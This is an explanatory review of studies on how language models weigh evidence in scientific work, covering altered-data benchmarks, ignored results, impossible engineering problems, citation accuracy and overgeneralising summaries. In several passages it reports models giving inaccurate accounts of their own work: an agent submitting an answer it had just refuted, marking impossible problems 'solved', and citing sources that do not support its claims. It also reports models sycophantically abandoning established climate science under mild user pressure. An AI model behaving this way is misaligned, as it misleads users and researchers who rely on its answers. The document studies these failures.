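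Models can err differently in long interactions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates were close to Bayesian early in a game but correlated less with ideal updates as play continued. The researchers warn that models may then underreact to new information or hold on to outdated hypotheses. Overreaction on EDB-Bio therefore doesn't show that models will overreact during a long research project.

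### Null results

Models' small average updates after inconclusive results on EDB-Bio are not necessarily correct, because a null result can be evidence against a hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as false if the held-back experiment finds no clear effect, so a null result for the same drug in another cell line should usually make the hypothesis less probable. In Tahoe, 88 per cent of the results are inconclusive, so small weights could add up. If ten null results were independent and each had a weight of −0.5 decibans, together they should lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.24, but a model that ignored them would stay at 0.50. The averages Igoe and colleagues report combine relevant null results with unrelated controls, so they can't show whether models wrongly ignore the relevant ones.

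Researchers often go wrong in the other direction, by treating a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites an analysis of abstracts in three leading psychology journals, in which researchers concluded that the effect was absent for 72 per cent of the non-significant findings they mentioned. Of 137 statements about non-significant findings, 23 per cent claimed that there was no effect in the population, 48 per cent described only the lack of a difference in the sample, and 18 per cent correctly reported that the result was not significant.

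Models trained on such papers could learn the same habit. The study examined the hypotheses that models propose. Nearly all the models proposed a null hypothesis in fewer than 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for people. This suggests that models rarely propose that an effect is absent, but the study didn't measure how they weigh a null result from a small study against one from a large study.

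### From measurements to theories

EDB-Bio's structured summaries make the task easier than it is in real research, where a reader has to find each result in a paper, notice flaws in the method and decide whether the experiment is relevant.

The hypotheses are also much narrower than theories. Each one predicts the outcome of a single measurement, and a fixed rule determines whether that outcome counts as support. The rule leaves little room for disputes about auxiliary assumptions, such as those that arise when a probe fails to detect deception. There may be no later measurement of the same kind that settles such a dispute, so a model's probability would be much harder to score.

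A model's results on EDB-Bio may not predict how well it judges theories. It may poorly estimate how a drug's effects carry over between cell lines because of gaps in its knowledge of biology, and those gaps might not matter for a theory in another field. A model that estimates those effects well could still fail to detect that an experiment does not test the theory its authors discuss.

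## Whether conclusions follow the data or prior expectations

On the shortcut view, models' conclusions should stay much the same when the data change. Researchers have tested this by altering the data and asking the same question again.

### The same question on altered data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this with 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about published biology studies by analysing the original data. The datasets record how active each gene is in individual cells. For every question, they chose in advance a statistic that determines the answer, such as a gene's average activity in each type of cell. They prepared altered copies of the data. In one copy, they only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which left the evidence intact. In another, they removed the evidence,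 for example by deleting the gene in question. In a third, they reversed the evidence so that the statistic pointed to a different option. They recalculated the statistic for every copy to check that the alteration had worked, and ran each agent afresh on each copy.

One benchmark question is which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". When they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, the data supported PAX7, but the agent still answered PECAM1. The benchmark gave it full marks each time.

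Zhang and Li propose a stricter score:

evidence-grounded accuracy = the share of cases in which an agent answers correctly on the intact data, *and* changes its answer or says that the data cannot decide when the evidence is withdrawn, *and* switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed

All 16 sets of runs answered the PECAM1 question correctly on the intact data. Only three, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, met the other two conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19 per cent. Two sets by GPT-5.6 Terra changed their answer to match the swap but kept PECAM1 after its deletion, without saying that the data were insufficient. An agent that had ruled out the other options would also keep PECAM1. The remaining 11 sets kept PECAM1 throughout.

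Two agents could run the same code on the intact data, get the same output and give the same answer, even if only one of them would switch to PAX7 when the values were swapped. Anyone who sees only the runs on the intact data has to give both agents the same mark, even after reading every step. An answer depends on the data only if different data would have changed it, so a test has to include different data.

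The table gives the results for all 18 questions, in per cent. Biomni is a biomedical agent with its own scaffold.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Says withdrawn data can't decide | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
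| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100 | not tested | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The first three agents, which share a scaffold, averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the data and 83 per cent without any, a difference of 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41 per cent. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it sometimes changed its answer when data were withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. If agents must explicitly state that data are missing to get credit, all six score between 17 and 28 per cent.

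Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions could be answered with a single statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, which left a small sample of 18. Opus 5.5 followed the reversed data 59 per cent of the time, but the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 39 to 80 per cent.

To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent. The GPT agents' results changed in the same way.

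These agents could therefore read the data well enough to be guided by them, as the elicitation view predicts, but they often gave the expected answer when they could recognise it from the names. One comparison fits this account less well. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents followed the reversal in 62 per cent of runs where they had also been right without data and in 57 per cent of the others. If recall were the whole explanation, the first figure should have been clearly lower than the second.

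The multiple-choice format explains part of the failure to react to withdrawn evidence. When Zhang and Li added an option to answer that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57 per cent of the runs with withdrawn evidence and in none of the runs with intact data. The option helped little with reversed data, which do support an answer.

### Evidence that agents gather and do not use

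Zhang and Li's score depends mainly on agents' answers, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues examined agents' written reasoning. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turned a sample of the written records, or traces, into diagrams. It labelled steps as, for example, hypotheses, tests or evidence, and linked two steps if the text showed that one informed, tested or contradicted the other. The researchers counted evidence as ignored if it informed no later step, and found that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces.

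In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

The overall figure is harder to interpret than this example. A whole trace counts as ignoring evidence if one result goes unused, and a careful chemist also collects results that turn out not to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models and tended to use its tools most, yet it ignored evidence in 81 per cent of its traces, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some unused. The rate was also lower in domains where agents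 must form and test hypotheses (60 per cent) than in those where they follow a known procedure (82 per cent).

The labelling may inflate the figure too. Ríos-García and colleagues told the labelling model to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence counts as ignored when links are missing. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with the model on 95.7 per cent of its labels and links, but people checking the links a model drew can easily overlook the ones it left out. The experts agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time, but they marked nearly everything as correct, so chance alone would produce almost as much agreement (their kappa was only 0.07).

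The figure of 26 per cent for beliefs revised after a refutation is a share of all sampled traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often agents revise a belief after a refutation. In the paper's table, 41 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces contain such a revision and 23 per cent contain a contradiction that the agent left unresolved. Another passage gives only 4 per cent for the revisions, so the rates for single models are uncertain.

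Written reasoning may also fail to show what produced an answer. An agent can use a result without mentioning it, or discuss a result that didn't affect its answer. This problem affects Zhang and Li's comparison less because the comparison is based on how answers change. It also used newer models than Ríos-García and colleagues did, so the age of the models can't fully explain why agents disregard evidence.

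### A simulator that leaves something out

An expectation can also come from a tool that a researcher gives the model. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent heats a plate of unknown material and fits a heat-flow simulator to the temperatures it measures. The agent can design up to four more experiments. It then reports the plate's conductivity and two other properties, each with a range it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value.

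In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out some of the plate's physics, such as a glued joint inside it or a conductivity that rises with temperature. The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly. In one example with a hidden joint, the best fit looks nearly perfect, but its conductivity is 12 per cent too low. The clue is a pattern in the remaining errors, which reach about 25 times the measurement noise.

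The table shows how often the models' ranges contained the true value on these 38 tasks. A well-calibrated model would score about 95 per cent. The last column gives the median number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the models produced per task at each setting.

| Model | Default setting (%) | Highest reasoning setting (%) | Tokens, default and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 98 | 20,800 and 98,300 |
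| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 100 | 3,300 and 19,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 93 | 3,500 and 75,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 89 | 2,700 and 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 | 90 | 7,400 and 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 8,200 and 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 21 | 800 and 8,200 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20 | 17 | 15,900 and 20,000 |

In one practice task, conductivity rose with temperature, and the agents had to report its value at room temperature, which was 0.70. Opus 5.5 ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly, and reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Its two fits gave different conductivities, and extending a straight line through them to room temperature would have given 0.71. GPT-6 Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's assumption nearly holds, and reported 0.70, with a range from 0.68 to 0.72.

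Weston and colleagues score such answers on a base-10 logarithmic scale:

interval score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Lower scores are better. Astra's range scores 0.025 and Opus 5.5's scores 2.66. A vague but honest range from 0.35 to 1.40 would have scored 0.60.

Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35 per cent of its runs on these tasks, while Astra did so in 66 per cent and Fable 5.2 in 89 per cent. Even when Opus 5.5 named it, its ranges contained the true value only 77 per cent of the time. Advising the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges in case the simulator was wrong had no effect. When Weston and colleagues described Astra's strategy to these models, the models' scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but their ranges contained the true value hardly more often, because the ranges narrowed as the estimates improved.

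These results confirm part of the pattern, since most of the models at default settings kept relying on an assumption that their own measurements contradicted. But the two best models rarely made this mistake, and more reasoning largely corrected it in the Claude 5.5 models. This is evidence against the idea that language models cannot revise an expectation in response to data. Longer output alone was not enough, as another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote about 70,000 tokens per task at its default setting, and its ranges contained the truth only 38 per cent of the time. The benchmark covers a single kind of experiment and has no human scores for comparison.

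### Calculating a limit and accepting a breach of it

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, removed the difficulty of reading data by giving 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some problems were physically impossible because the load or speed exceeded what the object could bear. In one, a beam that collapses at 1.701 times its reference load had to carry 2.211 times the reference load. The model had to calculate, among other things, the bending moment left after the load was removed, which has no valid value if the beam has collapsed. Claude Opus 5 replied that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a number for the moment and marked the problem "solved".

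Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two. When asked only to calculate the limit, all three had median errors of at most 0.014 per cent, yet they accepted some loads that were 10 to 30 per cent too high. Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems they received, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, without rejecting any of the 70 valid ones.

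The models may have accepted the problem to keep the valid answers, since the "solved" label covered four answers and three of them remained valid after collapse. Yang and Wang tested this by varying how many valid answers they asked for. If the explanation were right, Opus 5 should have rejected fewer impossible beams when it had more valid answers to lose, but its rejections rose from 14 to 18 out of 20. An unstated assumption about the beam's support explained some of the accepted problems. After Yang and Wang stated that assumption, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of 20 impossible beams, and in 13 of those 15 replies it stated that the load was impossible.

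The wording of the request made the clearest difference. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give full answers with a single label. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and rejected none of the valid designs.

These problems don't confirm that prior knowledge overrides evidence, because no remembered fact competes with the data. They do resemble the cases in which Zhang and Li's agents noticed a missing gene and answered anyway. Perhaps both formats lead models to expect that a question has an answer. A reader who sees only the final label wouldn't know that the model had already found the reason to reject it.

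### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

Keeping an established belief when one dataset contradicts it can be good reasoning. In another of Zhang and Li's questions, the expected answer was that the gene RHO is most active in rods, the light-sensitive cells used for night vision. They altered the data so that RHO appeared most active in cones, the cells used for colour vision. Claude Sonnet 5 found the highest RHO activity in cones, correctly concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data".

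Bayes' rule shows when a reader should keep a prior expectation that the data contradict. Suppose a dataset shows RHO as most active in cones, but the reader started with odds of 10,000 to 1 that it is most active in rods. A mix-up would produce this result in one dataset in 1,000 even if the reader were right, whereas a dataset would almost certainly show it if RHO really were most active in cones. The Bayes factor for rods is then about 0.001, or −30 decibans, which lowers the odds to 10 to 1. The reader should still answer rods, with a probability of 0.91. For a less familiar gene with initial odds of 20 to 1, the same data would lower the probability from 0.95 to about 0.02, and the reader should change the answer.

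A sensible reader with strong background knowledge would also follow reversed data more often once the gene names were hidden, because the codes give the reader no prior expectation to weigh against the data. The rise from 58 to 93 per cent therefore shows that prior knowledge matters, but not that the agents gave it too much weight. The wording of some questions adds to the doubt. The PECAM1 question, for example, asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and swapping two columns in a file does not change which marker the researchers used.

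A test could distinguish ignoring the data from reasonably distrusting it. A reader who distrusts a dataset for good reason can say what conflicts with what, becomes less confident, and looks for further evidence, for instance by checking whether other genes typical of rods are still expressed most in rods. The distrust should also depend on how well established the belief is. If the models simply preferred familiar biology in the puzzles about reversed records, their distrust did not depend on this.

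The agents' record on these criteria is mixed. When Claude agents kept the original answer after a reversal, they said that the data fully supported it in only 13 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent when they followed the reversal. Their average confidence fell from 90 on intact data to 77 on reversed data. But Zhang and Li report that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals in general (67 per cent compared with 61). Background knowledge gives little reason to reject an ordinary shift, so an agent that weighed it properly should have followed many more of them.

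Zhang and Li object that the agents distrust data only when the data contradict the expected answer. Some of this selectivity is reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to be an error than an expected one. A fairer test would vary how well established the expected answer is and how reliable the data are, and check whether an agent's confidence responds to both.

### Giving way to users

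Models that keep an expected answer despite contrary data may still abandon it when a user objects. UNESCO and University College London examined this in their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, and allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) covers its presentation at a United Nations climate conference in November 2026. Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the 15 models tested answered 90 per cent of neutral questions about climate science correctly, but eight in ten changed their responses when users mildly disagreed or introduced plausible but fabricated claims. Some agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

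Disagreement and fabricated claims call for different responses. A user's bare disagreement is weak evidence against an established finding, because some people will object whether or not it is true. If people were twice as likely to object to a false finding as to a true one, an objection would lower a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98. Repeating the objection would add almost nothing, because it would not be independent of the first. A fabricated study would be evidence if it existed, so a model that can't look it up has to judge whether it does. The eight-in-ten figure covers both kinds of pressure, so it doesn't measure how many models gave way to disagreement alone.

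The researchers also gave 33 models new information and asked whether it supported or contradicted established findings. Even the strongest averaged 75 per cent. A model that often gets this wrong will struggle to judge whether a challenge to a finding is serious.

In longer conversations, models can also reverse their judgments repeatedly. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a study of seven models, all since replaced, in which researchers repeated false statements and defended them in increasingly argumentative prompts. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, although nothing in the conversation should have changed its probability twice. All seven accepted false statements more easily on obscure topics. Models should be less confident about such topics, but their lack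 of knowledge does not make a false statement better evidence.

DeepSeek-R1 appeared easiest to persuade, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not interpret those answers reliably. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. However, a model that reversed its answer whenever someone questioned it would also correct every error, and it would give up every correct answer too. To rule this out, researchers need to question correct answers in the same words and count how many the model keeps.

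## Citations, summaries and pooled results in literature synthesis

The writer of a literature review has to judge repeatedly how results bear on claims. The writer picks papers to support each sentence, summarizes their findings and, in a meta-analysis, combines their numbers into one estimate. Language models now do all of this, and make different mistakes at each step.

### Real papers that do not support the sentence

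Older models often invented references. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o fabricated citations 78 to 90 per cent of the time when asked to cite recent literature. Models with search tools now do this much less. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open models ten biomedical search tools and a set of unsettled research questions. Of the 4,863 citations the models produced, only about 35 (0.7 per cent) were to papers that did not exist, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones were to papers that did not support the claim.

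In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91 per cent effective and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, but it attached the wrong identifier. Such a citation doesn't lead readers to the evidence, but the error isn't a misjudgement of how a result bears on a claim, and a reader who follows the link will see it at once. The error is harder to spot when the cited paper is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim.

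Jeong had GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of each cited paper and decide whether the paper supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the same citations. The table shows both models' verdicts as percentages.

| Judge | Supports | Partly supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37 | 47 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 28 | 11 |

The two judges differ by about five points on citations that give no support, but by 24 points on those that give full support. The middle category, partial support, also includes some of the most serious errors. Jeong had 25 of these citations judged again by a stricter rule, and 10 failed because the paper was tangential, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Jeong estimates that counting such cases would raise the share of unsupported citations to about 25 per cent.

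A person without medical training also checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had rejected or disagreed about. This reader rejected 6, while GLM-5.1 rejected 18 and Opus 4.7 rejected 11. Both models had also rejected five of the reader's six, including the eye study. The models may have been too strict about the other citations they rejected, or the reader may have accepted papers merely because they were on the right topic. Only specialists could settle this. The two models agreed with each other more (kappa 0.76) than either did with the reader (0.29 and 0.51), but models can make the same mistakes. Checking 149 citations against the full papers gave almost the same rate, 16.1 per cent, so reading only abstracts was probably not the main problem.

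The citations in the benchmark's model-written reference answers were much worse. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but about 74 per cent did not support the claim, so Jeong didn't use these citations for grading. Treating model-written answers as correct risks grading systems against bad evidence.

### Agents that search more and cite less accurately

A research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a report with links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions from two existing benchmarks. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. The table shows the results for eight of the models, in per cent.

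| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 91 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 90 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 84 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99 | 87 | 39 |

Almost every link worked and most pages were on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would trust these reports too much. Newer models were not always better, as Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.4. All eight models now have successors.

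These scores look much worse than Jeong's finding that 16 per cent of citations were unsupported, mainly because the scoring rules differ. Onweller and colleagues failed a citation if the page contradicted the facts, left them out or left them uncertain, so partial support counted as failure. If only full support counted, Jeong's models would score 37 or 61 per cent, depending on the judge, close to the range in the table.

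More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages stayed on topic. The researchers think models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

The way they paired sentences with sources could account for part of the fall. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the model may not have meant it to cover. If agents write longer passages per citation after more searching, they will fail more often under this rule even if they confuse nothing. The check on support also depends on a model judge, which the researchers adjusted after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

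One remedy is to tie each statement to an exact sentence in a paper, as Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026) do in *SciTrue: Evidence-Grounded Claim Verification in Science*. Their system, which shares its name with the competition entry by Bao and colleagues, retrieves papers on a claim, extracts the most relevant sentence from each and labels it as full or conditional support or refutation. It also records the conditions, such as the use of mice, and whether the sentence reports a main finding or only background. It then writes a summary, splits it into smaller claims and shows the source sentence and paragraph for each, so a reader can check the judgement without searching the whole paper.

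Two annotators with science degrees checked about 300 citations from each of three systems. SciTrue handled context and assumptions correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-4o with web search and 51 per cent for Perplexity Sonar Pro. SciTrue runs on GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o came from the surrounding software. But the comparison favours SciTrue, since several criteria reward information it was designed to display, such as the credibility of a source. Its score of 97 per cent for factual accuracy also means less than it seems to, because the annotators checked only whether the cited sentence or an equivalent appeared in the article, and SciTrue takes its sentences from the articles.

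### Summaries that widen a finding

A summary can cite the right paper and still overstate its result. Suppose a paper reports that, in 200 scripted conversations, a probe separated lies from honest answers 91 per cent of the time. One summary might be "The probe separates lies from honest answers", and a shorter one "Probes detect deception". The first omits the sample and changes the past tense to the present, which turns a report of one test into a claim about how the probe generally behaves. The second is a clearer scope error, because it extends the finding to other probes and to kinds of deception the test did not cover.

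Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for generalised conclusions. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it used the present tense, recommended an action or made a generic statement, meaning a claim about a whole category that doesn't indicate how many members it covers. One of their examples is "Parental warmth is protective". Overall, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract.

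They also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Because this is a ratio of odds, the share of summaries with such a conclusion may differ by much less than a factor of five. For example, if 40 per cent of the experts' summaries contained one (an invented figure), about 76 per cent of the models' summaries would.

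Overall, instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion, compared with a plain request. The table shows the percentage of summaries with such a conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
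| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Unlike the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced narrower summaries when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they did not test this. They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, the share of generalised conclusions still doubled from 20 to 40 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance for that model.

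The study's rates mix trivial changes with serious ones because the measure covers the form of a sentence and not whether the evidence justifies it. One model changed a finding that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats into a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them, which counts as a generalisation but would mislead few readers. A more serious change involved a trial which found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the doses and the time limit and adds a claim about safety.

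Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the conditions under which a finding holds are part of the finding, so a summary that leaves them out makes a different claim. Even scientists may not notice the omission, because they are used to generic sentences. Models may accept such sentences even more readily, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may make them seem normal where people would be cautious.

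Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of human summaries with those of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowd workers ranked the human summaries above each model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 more coherent. The texts included science articles and legal documents. A scope error should lower a faithfulness score, but any other distortion would too, so the study can't show whether newer models generalise less.

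The choice of standard affected the comparison between people and models. When Liu and colleagues checked the science summaries only against their source articles, people scored below the average of the five models. When they also checked the claims against outside knowledge, people no longer scored below that average, because some of what people had added was correct background. A test that penalises every addition to the source would treat a helpful explanation and an unjustified generalisation alike.

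### Extracting and pooling numbers

Pooling results requires first extracting a complete record of each one from the papers: which variable predicts which outcome, the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size. Tan and D’Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on this task with 52 papers from five fields. The table gives average F1 scores for the two models.

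| What the models had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with their statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The models could often find single facts but almost never put together a complete record. One wrong field made the whole record count as wrong, and a single expert prepared the correct answers. The score of zero is also hard to reconcile with the paper's error analysis, which reports that models found 45 per cent of the complete records in papers with few results, though that analysis may have counted partly correct records. Both models worked without code or other tools, and GPT-5.2 is no longer current.

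In tasks involving pairs, the models swapped the predictor and the outcome in 15.5 per cent of the incorrect records. A correlation is the same in both directions, so this mistake may leave the number unchanged but change the claim it supports. A review could then cite evidence that burnout predicts low compassion as evidence that low compassion predicts burnout. Regression coefficients usually depend on the direction, so with a swapped regression the coefficient would be wrong too.

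On the tasks that also required a method, another 21.6 per cent of the incorrect records combined a real pair of variables with the wrong method, effect size or condition. This happened most often in papers that analyse the same variables several times. For example, a paper might report a correlation of 0.45 for all participants and 0.12 for those over 60, and a model might record 0.45 for the older group. Every part of the record would appear in the paper, so a quick check could easily miss the error.

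A number can also acquire the wrong sign, for instance if a model subtracts the treated group's score from the control group's instead of the reverse. The effect on a pooled estimate depends on how much weight the study carries. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, and

pooled estimate = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

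Suppose three studies measure the benefit of a treatment, with these invented results.

| Study | Effect | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.05 | 400 |

The pooled estimate is (20 + 30 + 100) ÷ 600 = 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.17 to 0.33. If a model reverses the sign of study C, the estimate becomes (20 + 30 − 100) ÷ 600 = −0.08. The upper end of the interval is then just below zero, so a clear benefit becomes a small but statistically significant harm. If the model reverses the sign of study A instead, the estimate falls only to 0.18. In general, reversing a study's sign moves the estimate by twice the study's effect multiplied by its share of the total weight.

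The interval is just as narrow after the error as before, so someone who sees only the pooled figure would not notice it. A reviewer who looks at the separate studies would see that one contradicts the others and could go back to the paper.

Small errors also caused large failures in Tan and D'Souza's test. Models had to count the studies with more than 100 participants, which requires a correct sample size for almost every paper, and they got the count right only 20 per cent of the time. Giving a model all the papers in a field at once, instead of one by one, lowered the average F1 across all tasks from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2. Correct extraction would not remove the bias that arises because journals publish too few null results, and *Generics in science communication* warns that models may not adjust for this bias the way trained reviewers do.

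### Comparisons with experts

On other parts of literature synthesis, models match or outperform experts. OpenScholar answers research questions by searching 45 million open-access papers, drafting an answer, criticising the draft and searching again to fill gaps. It then checks that its citations support its statements. Asai and colleagues asked 16 scientists to compare its answers with 108 written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 70 per cent of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51 per cent of the time when it used a small model trained for the task. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system about 32 per cent of the time.

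The published version of the OpenScholar study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reported that the system produces summaries for less than a penny. The experts in the comparison wrote answers to single questions rather than full literature reviews, and spent about an hour on each answer. OpenScholar's main advantages were broader coverage and good organisation, which might be expected of a system that can search millions of papers in moments. Its citations were about as accurate as the experts'. The scientists' preferences don't show whether OpenScholar stated each finding at the right scope, and the comparison did not involve extracting effect sizes for a meta-analysis.

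*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries for specialists written by experts, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet's summaries scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness and the experts' scored 9.14. The experts' summaries also scored higher for usefulness, 8.14 to 7.34, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because the study was small, this is weak evidence that the two are equally useful. GPT-4o scored clearly below the experts on correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness.

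Spitale and Germani point to two more successes. In one study, physicians judged the best models' summaries of clinical texts equivalent to experts' in 45 per cent of cases and better in 36 per cent. Models that screen papers for a review now find at least as many of the relevant ones as people do, though they also let through more irrelevant ones. Spitale and Germani think these tasks tolerate missing detail. A physician can supply the context of a clinical note, and a reviewer can reject an irrelevant paper after opening it.

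They worry more that a researcher might save a summary that was good enough for screening and later paste it into a grant application or a guideline, where the missing conditions matter. Nobody has tracked a machine-written summary through this kind of reuse, but people were making the same mistake long before language models. Spitale and Germani cite a 2009 study that traced the citations around a single biomedical claim. Authors had repeated findings without their conditions and turned hypotheses into facts merely by citing them, and these distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

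## Language models as reviewers of papers

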